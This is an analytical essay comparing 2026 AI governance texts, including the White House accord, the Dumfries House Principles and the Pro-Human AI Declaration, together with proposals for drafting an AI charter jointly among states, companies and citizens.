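While governments were slow to ratify treaties on AI, the companies that build frontier models helped produce two much shorter texts. President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, and King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. A third text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, came from civil society leaders who had met in New Orleans that January and excluded the large AI companies. None of the three is law. They differ most on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The accord lets companies keep developing it under audit, the Dumfries text recommends prudence, and the declaration would ban it for now.

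### One accord with two names

The White House accord goes by two names. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute. Other reports, such as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), describe a White House accord on "super intelligence". These are almost certainly the same document, because Trump and the same six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on the same day to the same mix of internal controls, audits and board oversight, and nobody has reported a second signing.

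A security failure helped persuade them to take part. Duball traces the latest push for safety to the hacking of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI faces a class action over the incident, and on the day of the signing The New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. Several developers had also called for slower development of the most advanced AI.

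Duball counts four points in the accord, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) counts four layers of controls and audits. Read together with Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, they suggest the following scheme:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. It also gives its oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into computer systems.
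2. **Internal audits.** The company checks that these controls work.
3. **External audits.** Independent assessors check them again.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board reviews reports on the company's progress.

Companies already handle their accounts in much the same way. A large listed American company has financial controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of independent directors. In 2002, after the Enron fraud, Congress added penalties to enforce this arrangement. A federal board now inspects the accounting firms, and an executive who willfully certifies false accounts can be imprisoned for up to twenty years.

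The AI accord has the same layers but not the penalties. Duball describes its requirements for outside assessments as broad and reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The auditors will also have a harder job than accountants, who can check a company's books against agreed accounting rules, because there is no comparable test for whether a model is aligned.

### What "morally binding" means

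Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means that no court will enforce it. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That anger could do the company serious harm, but this depends on who is president and what his priorities are at the time.

Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are complex and very hard for outsiders to get into. Developers do know their own models best, but the accord's third layer relies on outside auditors, who can't do their job if outsiders can't understand the models.

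A broken promise might still have consequences under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has sued some for breaking their own privacy policies. Trump did not seem to have this in mind. Duball notes that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the Commission. Investors might also sue a publicly traded company that falsely told them it was keeping the accord.

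Reports conflict on future legislation. According to Open Magazine, the White House was weighing whether to give the accord legal force, but Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose a federal law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

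### Ten principles from Dumfries House

King Charles's text began with a private meeting on 17 September at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had invited about 30 AI leaders and that a royal official said beforehand he would listen rather than give his views. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that he nevertheless warned the guests of existential dangers, and that the day ended with no commitments. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then ran confidential talks on the wording for the rest of the autumn.

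Paraphrased from the list in Thesis9, the ten principles are:

1. Human progress depends on AI.
2. Caution at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI has to serve people and the environment.
4. People with power over AI are responsible for how they use it and should have to answer for it.
5. Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
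7. Developers should design AI to be safe, honest and transparent.
8. People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

The first principle is an odd way to open a bill of rights, since it praises what the rest of the list is supposed to restrain. The second comes closest to addressing how fast to build more powerful AI, but it sets no test of caution, so a company could call almost any release schedule prudent.

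Each principle comes with more specific "practical implications", the best known of which is the right to appeal to a human being. Thesis9, drawing on Politico, lists two others: children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI, and data centers may not be sustainable, environmentally or politically, if companies build them without involving people who live nearby. The text also tells developers to address the technology's unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

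### Who took part and who signed

The Ditchley Foundation names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors, along with people from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy. Four of the six White House signers therefore contributed, counting DeepMind as part of Google. The foundation also mentions "other major technology companies" but does not name Meta or xAI.

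Nobody appears to have signed the principles. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that they carry no list of signatories, so Thesis9 goes too far when it writes that companies "put their names to" them. Campaigners can quote the principles back at OpenAI because George Osborne of OpenAI publicly welcomed them. If a company only sent someone to the talks, campaigners would first have to show that it had agreed to the principles.

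The King acknowledged that the drafting had involved robust debate and some disagreement. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't tell who objected to what, or which stronger proposals the group dropped. The delegates at Philadelphia also debated in secret, but they then sent their text to elected conventions that could reject it. The Dumfries text went from the private talks to a reception at Buckingham Palace with no such step in between.

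Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and head of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, gave the principles only a qualified welcome in comments to the BBC. According to Thesis9, he said that recent cyberattacks and warnings that AI could soon break the encryption protecting online data show that companies can't go on acting as if they alone decide what happens. He also criticized governments for courting AI companies with incentives while those companies warn about their own products. The principles do little to address his criticism, because they leave each company to judge its own conduct.

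The Dumfries principles resemble Henry I's charter of 1100 more than Magna Carta, to which The Times compared them by calling them the "Machina Carta". In 1215 armed opponents forced terms on the ruler they wanted to restrain, whereas in 2026 the companies helped write their own terms and the king hosted. Nobody could make Henry keep his charter, but the barons still found it useful against King John 115 years later, and the Dumfries principles might one day be useful in the same way.

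### A declaration without the companies

The Pro-Human AI Declaration came from a group of union leaders, clergy and campaigners from the American left and right. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, helped bring them together. They agreed on the text in New Orleans in January 2026 and published it in March. Leaving out the large AI companies kept them from softening the text.

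The declaration has five parts. The part on keeping humans in charge contains the boldest demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The same part calls for off switches on powerful systems and a ban on designs that let AI copy itself, improve itself without human involvement or resist being shut down.

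Another part opposes AI monopolies and calls for democratic control over major changes to work and society. The part on protecting the human experience covers children, family life and addictive chatbots, and would require bots to identify themselves as bots. The part on human agency and liberty rejects legal personhood for AI and would give people rights over their data. The last part would make developers legally liable for harm, with criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

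The ban on superintelligence is temporary, so it is more flexible than the Oviedo Convention's ban on heritable gene editing. But the declaration doesn't name anyone to decide when its two conditions are met. A company and its critics could each find a few hundred researchers who share their view of whether the company's plan is safe. To turn the demand into law, drafters would have to choose a body to make the decision and define superintelligence in a way that regulators could apply before anyone had built it.

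The declaration's supporters include Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could hardly agree on why humans should stay in charge, but they agree that humans should, which is the kind of agreement Maritain described. The unions and churches behind the text are also well organized, which Chilton and Versteeg found to matter when people try to defend a right.

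The declaration has no legal effect, and the companies it is meant to restrain haven't agreed to it. Iceland's drafters had a similar problem because they left out the parliamentary parties that could stop their text. Opposition was less of an obstacle for the civil society leaders in New Orleans, because they were writing a program for voters and legislators, and people can campaign for it even if companies oppose it.

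The three texts only partly support the conclusion that companies weaken whatever they help to write. The declaration's supporters would lose little under a ban, so they could easily sign a tough text. Weak wording can also occur without company authors. Governments kept companies out of the votes on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and still left each country to choose how to deal with private companies.

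### A bill of rights from one administration

An earlier American AI charter had already lapsed. On 4 October 2022 President Joe Biden's science office published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, after a year of consulting companies, researchers and the public. Under its five principles, systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate unfairly. People should have control over their data, know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a result, and be able to turn to a human instead where appropriate.

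Neither Congress nor the states ever voted on the Blueprint, unlike the Bill of Rights of 1791. Its legal notice stated that it was not binding and did not constitute government policy. Some of its contents nevertheless became binding on federal agencies for a while. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies that by 1 December they must adopt safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or, in most cases, stop using it. The safeguards included human review for people harmed by an automated decision.

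Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, and the Blueprint, then 27 months old, disappeared from the White House website along with the rest of the old administration's pages. The idea of a right to human review survived the change of government. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced the 2024 instructions with a memo that still told agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, for AI with serious effects on people. A later budget director can withdraw that memo.

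### Preparing law or displacing it

The texts compare as follows.

| | Who wrote it | Who approved it | Enforcement | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 2026 | The White House and six companies | Trump and the six companies signed | None announced; embarrassment and presidential displeasure | No known procedure; a company can stop complying |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Company participants and others, in talks run by the Ditchley Foundation | Nobody formally | None; critics can quote it | No known procedure |
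| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Civil society leaders, without large AI companies | Its supporters signed | None; supporters can lobby for it | Its organizers can issue a new version |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | Biden's science office, after consultation | The White House published it | None of its own; budget office rules from 2024 | A new president could drop it, and did |

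People who defend voluntary commitments argue that companies can work out in practice what legislators later require. The best evidence for this is a California law for which such commitments provided a model. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the precautions they will take. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House accord, California's governor signed the law, which requires the largest developers to publish them. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for a violation, which includes breaking their own framework.

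In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, which they intended to keep until regulations covered the same issues. Biden's executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump later revoked the order, and Congress did not replace it with a law.

Critics of voluntary commitments worry that a pledge will remove the pressure for a law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this in 2000, and a simple example loosely based on their model shows how it can happen. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and cost the companies 10. A campaign for the law costs 3 and succeeds half the time. Campaigners gain 5 on average by spending 3, so they go ahead, and the companies lose 5 on average.

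Now the companies offer voluntary measures from which the public gains 4 and the companies lose 4. The law would add only 6 more, so a campaign would gain 3 on average but take 3 to run, and campaigners have no reason to start one. The companies lose 4 instead of 5. The public also does better, because it gets 4 for certain, whereas the campaign would have brought it 5 on average and taken 3 to run, leaving 2.

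The public gains from the deal only if the companies deliver more than half of what they promised. If they deliver exactly half, the public gets 2, which is no better than if it had kept campaigning, and if they deliver less, it would have been better off campaigning. Campaigners who expected half or less would carry on, since a law would still add at least 8, enough to make the campaign worthwhile. The danger is therefore that people will trust the pledge more than they should.

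In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored how well the sixteen companies that had joined the 2023 White House commitments were keeping them, based on the companies' public disclosures. The average score was a little over half. OpenAI did best, at 83 percent, while eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some may have had good security that they didn't describe, so the scores probably understate what companies did. But promises that outsiders can't check are little help in deciding whether a law is needed.

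An older study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox supports the same conclusion. It examined Responsible Care, a voluntary program that American chemical companies started after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. The program had no real penalties in the period studied, and its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside it. Weak performers may have joined for the good publicity. The White House accord has far fewer members, which makes it easier to notice when one falls short, but it also came with no announced penalty.

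Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm. Duball calls the accord a stopgap, since Congress was already deadlocked. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological progress and a lack of consensus had made his chamber's earlier AI proposals obsolete. On this evidence, the accord probably did little to hinder federal legislation in September 2026, because no law was going to pass anyway. It could be a greater hindrance later if an accident or an election makes a law possible and the companies can argue that they already have audits.

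In Britain, the Dumfries principles seem less likely to hinder a binding agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended the launch and, according to ABC News, wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI when Britain hosts the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. A government that wants a binding text can borrow from the principles, starting with the right of appeal. Hassabis instead praises the initiative, in The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about human values.

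State AI laws in the United States are the most vulnerable. Congress has already tried to override them, and its members could cite the White House accord as a reason to try again. If they succeeded without passing federal rules, California's fines could be replaced by the accord, which binds the same companies only morally.

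## Could states, companies and citizens draft an AI charter together?

The White House and six companies wrote their accord without campaigners, and the campaigners behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration kept the large AI companies out. Several scholars and activists have proposed that governments, companies and campaigners draft one text together. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent of Americans favored immediate federal regulation of AI and 63 percent favored pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. Austin adds that few people have described what more democratic AI governance would look like.

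The proposals suggest four possible routes.

| Route | Who drafts | Who votes on the text | Who ratifies | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body with seats for non-state actors | The body's committees, after governments create it | Delegates of governments, companies and the public | States | National courts and regulators; the body hears complaints |
| Treaty with company commitments attached | Governments, with companies negotiating their own part | Governments | States ratify and companies sign contracts | Courts and regulators for the treaty, arbitrators for the contracts |
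| Joint declaration that later becomes law | A mixed group | The group, usually by consensus | Nobody at first, legislatures later | Critics, until a legislature or court gives it force |
| Citizens' assembly whose text states ratify | Citizens chosen at random, with expert advice | The same citizens | States, perhaps after referendums | States that have ratified |

### Who would start, and with what leverage

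A treaty body with seats for non-state actors would resemble the ILO, where employers and unions vote alongside governments. *A New Charter of Rights for the Global AI Revolution*, an essay by Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Mark Esposito, proposed something close to this around 2018. United Nations University published it without endorsing it. The proposed global institution would be independent or under the UN, and guided by a jointly written charter. Its members would have to accept that innovation, openness and equity outweigh national interests, which is a lot to ask of governments. The essay did not propose a voting rule. Unions won their ILO votes in 1919 because governments needed labor peace. Frontier developers have similar leverage today, but it is hard to see what the public could withhold to win a vote.

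In March 2024, Guerreschi and Savio's *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* proposed starting with states alone. As few as seven would design the process and recruit dozens more, much as the Annapolis meeting led to the one in Philadelphia. An elected assembly would then write a charter that became binding once 65 percent of the participating states ratified it, for example 26 out of 40. The United States and China could join at any point, perhaps with somewhat more voting power than the rest.

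The comparison with 1787 is weakest on leverage. Virginia and Pennsylvania, two of the largest states, attended the Philadelphia convention, and Rhode Island, which stayed away, depended on trade with its neighbors. Seven medium-sized countries have no such leverage over the United States or China. Guerreschi and Savio hope to create it through a public-private consortium that would build its own advanced AI. But Stanger cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $700 billion on new infrastructure in 2026, which few groups of countries could match. Smaller states might do better by setting joint conditions for access to their markets, as the EU does.

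Companies cannot ratify a treaty, because international law allows only states and the organizations they create to make treaties. But companies can sign contracts, and a treaty could require its member states to obtain them. The clothing industry has a precedent for such contracts. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and global unions signed a safety accord with binding arbitration, and the ILO provided a neutral chair. The unions later brought two cases against brands, one of which agreed to pay $2.3 million. A frontier AI developer could likewise promise to admit inspectors and to accept arbitration if it refused them. The contract would have to name someone with the right to bring a claim, which the White House accord doesn't appear to do.

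A joint declaration would be the quickest option. The NETmundial meeting of 2014 finished one in two days, though any group that objected strongly enough could soften a clause. Turning a declaration into law takes much longer, and a government or a strong movement has to keep pushing for it.

### Landemore's global assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has the most developed plan for a citizens' assembly. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, made an early case for one. In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out three stages that could run at different speeds:

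1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do and what it should never do. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, more than any government can reach. A first draft could be ready within months, and it would show where regions disagree.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The UN would convene it.

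The resulting charter would bind governments only through reputation, as the Universal Declaration does. Landemore adds that a country refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favorable supplies of chips. That threat might work on a small country but would hardly work on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips other countries want.

Ireland and France, which she cites as proof that national assemblies work, have mixed records. An assembly can write a good text, but it still needs a legislature willing to act on it. Ireland's parliament took up an assembly's advice on abortion, and 66 percent of voters approved the change in 2018. In 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments that grew out of another assembly, after the government had changed the wording. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of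 150 citizens "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them.

Some of the groundwork for a global citizens' assembly exists. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organizers were setting one up, with climate as its first subject. In July 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign published recommendations for bringing citizens' deliberation into the UN's next Global Dialogue.

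Stanger wants civil society to build a rival system without waiting for states or inviting the companies, because she thinks private firms are already writing a constitution. Public libraries, unions and congregations would run small AI systems for their own communities, and people could take their history from one provider to another, as they do with a phone number. She estimates that the first three years would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which philanthropists could afford. The right to leave a provider is attractive because people can use it without going to court. But a library with its own AI cannot stop a frontier developer from building something dangerous, so her plan would work better as a complement to a charter than as a replacement.

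### Constitutions for AI models

AI companies also use the word "constitution" for documents about their own models. In January 2026 the frontier developer Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude. Carlsmith (2026), who helped write it, defines such a text in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* as a description of the values and behavior its makers intend for an AI system. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to produce example conversations and rank possible answers, and that the company can train later models on the results. The primary audience is Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*.

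A commentary in Lawfare finds similarities between Claude's constitution and a traditional one, since it sets out general values that override any other instruction to the model. But it has no authority over Anthropic, the company that wrote it, or over any government. If a benefits office used Claude to refuse someone's claim, the claimant could not sue under Claude's constitution, because the office never agreed to it and it gives claimants no rights.

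In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object that one company drafts, applies and revises the document. They also report that an Anthropic spokesperson said models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Carlsmith concedes that the word "constitution" can mislead, and thinks of the document more as a guide for raising the model than as a law.

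Two proposals would give the public control over these texts. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that citizens draft a constitution that developers must use in training every frontier model in their country. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that 100 randomly chosen Americans receive three months of briefings, then select three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and petitioners. Only models trained on one of the three would qualify for certain federal contracts. Frazier's proposal would impose no new duty on companies, but it would influence only those that want these contracts.

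Either proposal could help carry out a charter. If the charter guaranteed an appeal to a human, developers could train models to explain how to reach one whenever they turn someone down. Training is imperfect, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a separate law would still have to require the benefits office to employ someone to hear appeals.

### What the public has drafted so far

The best-known experiment in public drafting for AI took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers removed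 duplicates, nonsense and abuse, which left 275 statements.

Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and they kept statements that scored above roughly 0.72. A statement therefore needed strong support in both groups, not just overall. If one group is twice as large as the other, a statement that 99 percent of the large group and 60 percent of the small group support has 86 percent support overall, but it scores only 0.59 and fails. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

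This partly answers the criticism in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if it is large and distinctive enough for the software to detect. The software would count a religious group with 1 percent of the participants as part of one of the two larger groups.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own constitution. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse. The evidence that the model did what the public asked is weaker, because Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely it followed the text. The organizers also set the number of ideas in the public's constitution to match the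 company's. Anthropic had no obligation to use the result afterward, and Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote the 2026 constitution with advice from a few outside experts.

Taiwan's government gave the public more influence on a narrower question. Stanger recounts that in 2024 the government recruited 447 people by text-message lottery to discuss fake videos that promoted investment scams. Support for forcing platforms to reveal their algorithms fell by 27.5 points once participants had weighed the drawbacks, a change that opinion polls can't capture. Nearly nine in ten backed labels for AI-generated content. A ministry that wanted rules was waiting for the results, and within months the government had put disclosure rules for such videos into law.

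### Drafting with people who want to wreck the draft

A global consultation would also attract trolls, lobbyists and foreign agents. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem with 1,000 imaginary citizens who propose rules for an AI system and a committee of 50 that votes on them. Developers hold 25 of the seats, and randomly drawn citizens hold the rest. Honest members recognize a harmful rule 85 percent of the time, and bad-faith members vote for one 95 percent of the time.

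The researchers counted a run as a success if at least 90 percent of the adopted rules were harmless, and they wanted at least 95 percent of runs to succeed. The process met that standard with up to 55 percent of citizens acting in bad faith when those citizens proposed harmful rules, up to 80 percent when they only flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, and up to 65 percent when they mixed the two.

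These figures sound reassuring, but they depend on the assumption that every developer is honest. The study's own probabilities show how much. With 22 bad-faith members, a harmful rule gets 22 × 0.95 + 28 × 0.15, or about 25 votes on average, which is enough to pass. If all the developers are honest, bad-faith citizens need 22 of the 25 citizen seats to reach that number. If developers are no more honest than anyone else, 44 percent bad faith across the committee is enough. (The process becomes unreliable before that point, because votes vary by chance.)

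The results also depend heavily on the share of seats that developers hold. When at least three quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, the typical share of harmless rules was zero if developers held a quarter of the seats, 58 percent if they held half, and 100 percent if they held three quarters. A committee with that many developers would be safe only if one trusted developers completely, and then there would be little need for a charter. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that giving developers so many seats reduces citizens' power.

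Their finding about workload may be more useful to drafters. The committee could handle 20 items a round. Even with no bad faith, 465 items were still waiting at the end of an average run, and only 77 percent of the harmless proposals had made it into the text. A worldwide consultation would produce far more proposals, so whoever sorts them would have much of the real power.

### When a charter would take effect

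A treaty's drafters also decide which ratifications bring it into force. To take effect, the Paris Agreement on climate change needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. China and the United States, with about 38 percent between them, joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force that November, less than a year after its adoption.

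The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries with nuclear technology ratify it. Thirty years later it is still not in force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The requirement had a sensible purpose, since no nuclear power wanted to give up testing while a rival could continue.

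To apply both rules to AI, suppose the United States has 50 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 20 percent. France, Germany, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have 4 percent each, Britain, India and South Korea have 3 percent each, and all other countries share the remaining 5 percent. These figures are invented. One draft requires 55 states that together hold 55 percent of computing power, and the other requires the nine countries named above.

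| Who ratifies | Share of computing power | 55 states and 55 percent | All nine named countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States and China | 30% | Not in force | Not in force |
| Everyone except the United States | 50% | Not in force | Not in force |
| Everyone except China | 80% | In force | Not in force |
| Everyone except India | 97% | In force | Not in force |
| The United States and China alone | 70% | Not in force | Not in force |
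| The nine named countries alone | 95% | Not in force | In force |

The list gives each of the nine a veto, including India with its 3 percent, while the Paris-style rule gives one only to the United States. Lowering the threshold to 45 percent would remove the American veto, but if the United States then stayed out, the others would need China, which could demand concessions for joining. Russia was in this position with the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty with a similar rule. After the United States refused to join, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004 after the EU had agreed to back Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

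With a 25 percent threshold, neither the United States nor China could block the charter, but without them it would cover at most 30 percent of computing power. That would be enough for some rules. A country that guarantees its citizens an appeal to a human loses little if China does not, so this right could take effect with a handful of ratifications. But a country that alone accepts a limit on developing superintelligence may fall behind. Drafters could put both rules in one charter and delay the limit until the main rivals had joined.

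Computing power is also harder to count than emissions. An American company may own chips in the Emirates and rent them to a customer in France, and the charter would have to specify which country the chips count toward. The Paris negotiators avoided disputes over changing figures by using the latest emissions that countries had reported by the day of adoption. But their thresholds do not stop members from leaving. The United States left for the second time in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force without it.

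### Rivals who could check on each other

American developers and officials often argue that if they slow down, China will win. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, which feeds them all for days. If one leaves to catch a hare, he gets a small but certain meal, and the stag escapes. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter chases the hare only out of fear that someone else will.

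Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, and racing is worth 3 whatever the other does. A country that slows down while its rival races gets 0, so it should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. Now suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival early enough for the honest country to resume racing and end up with 2. Inspection then lowers the threshold to 50 percent, even if nobody punishes the cheating country.

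The argument fails if a government values the lead for its own sake. Suppose racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 5 and a shared slowdown is worth 4. Trusting the rival then only makes cheating more tempting, and inspectors would have to expose cheating fast enough to bring its payoff below 4. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies publicly agreed that the pace should ease, which is consistent with the stag hunt, but they gave up nothing by saying so. No one outside the two governments knows which set of payoffs is closer to their thinking.

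Verification is weak so far. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators continuing access to their systems, much like that of employees. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want a witness that all sides trust, and they consider a citizens' assembly independent enough. Even a trusted assembly would need engineers with access to both Chinese and American data centers. The nuclear test ban treaty offers some encouragement, because its monitoring stations have operated for decades and detected North Korea's tests even though the treaty is not in force. But a forbidden training run may be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground for thousands of miles, because it could look much like ordinary work in a data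 center.

### Companies as authors

Companies that help to write a charter may write it to serve their own interests. OpenAI has published a plan for a new social contract, which includes a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, warns that such plans probably serve their authors first, but takes this one seriously because politicians have offered nothing as comprehensive. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body modeled on Wall Street's industry-funded self-regulator. Stanger thinks it would repeat the mistake of Facebook's Oversight Board, because the industry would again be supervising itself.

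Excluding companies entirely would also cause problems, because they know what their models can do and would have to carry out most of the rules. Companies could have votes without a veto, as employers do in the ILO. A charter body could limit them further by letting them vote on technical standards but only speak on rights. It would also need its own budget and staff, because companies could get their way if they supplied the money and people.

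In Landemore's plan, companies could influence the text even without a vote, because their chatbots would collect and summarize the public's answers. She cites a comparison by The Economist in which 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries surveyed, and some were more secular or individualist than any society. She suggests having several models debate the summary and recording their disagreements, though she admits that a few companies would still control all of the models. Publishing the public's answers, with names removed, would be a stronger safeguard, because anyone could check the summary against them.

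Antitrust law creates a different risk. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. The main evidence is an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September urging the industry to ease its pace, which the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

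Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Similarly, American law generally protects companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, but not rivals who privately agree to hold back their products. A charter that governments adopt and write into law is therefore much safer for companies than a pact among themselves. The legal risk of contracts attached to a treaty would fall somewhere in between, and any limit on the pace of development should be backed by a statute or a waiver.

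### People outside the process

A consultation through chatbots would miss most of the world. Even a billion users are only about an eighth of humanity, and Guerreschi and Savio count more than three billion people who have no internet connection or cannot read. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. This is true, but the excluded suffered in the meantime. After the framers at Philadelphia left slavery in place, it lasted more than seventy years and took a civil war to end.

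Random selection would reach people who never use a chatbot. An assembly of 1,000 that reflected the world's population would have about 175 Indians, 170 Chinese and 42 Americans. American senators might well refuse to ratify what it wrote. The organizers would also need the Chinese government's permission to draw names in China, and its promise not to punish anyone for what they said. A global assembly could still have a strong moral claim, but making its membership fairer would also make it less representative of who holds power over AI.

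### Too early or too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to any charter for a new technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on it that changing it is expensive.

The 2023 experiment shows how quickly early judgments about AI become outdated. Its organizers rejected the proposal that AI should report illegal activity because a chatbot could not do so. Today's AI agents can send email, so whether they should report a crime is now a practical question. But waiting to draft a charter is also risky, because the public will probably lose bargaining power as machines take over work that people could once refuse to do.

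Drafters can act early and still allow for correcting mistakes by setting a date to reconsider the rule. A review clause keeps the rule in force unless the members change it, while an expiry clause ends it unless they renew it. With an expiry clause, a minority that can block renewal can threaten to let the rule lapse, the kind of threat that worried Madison.

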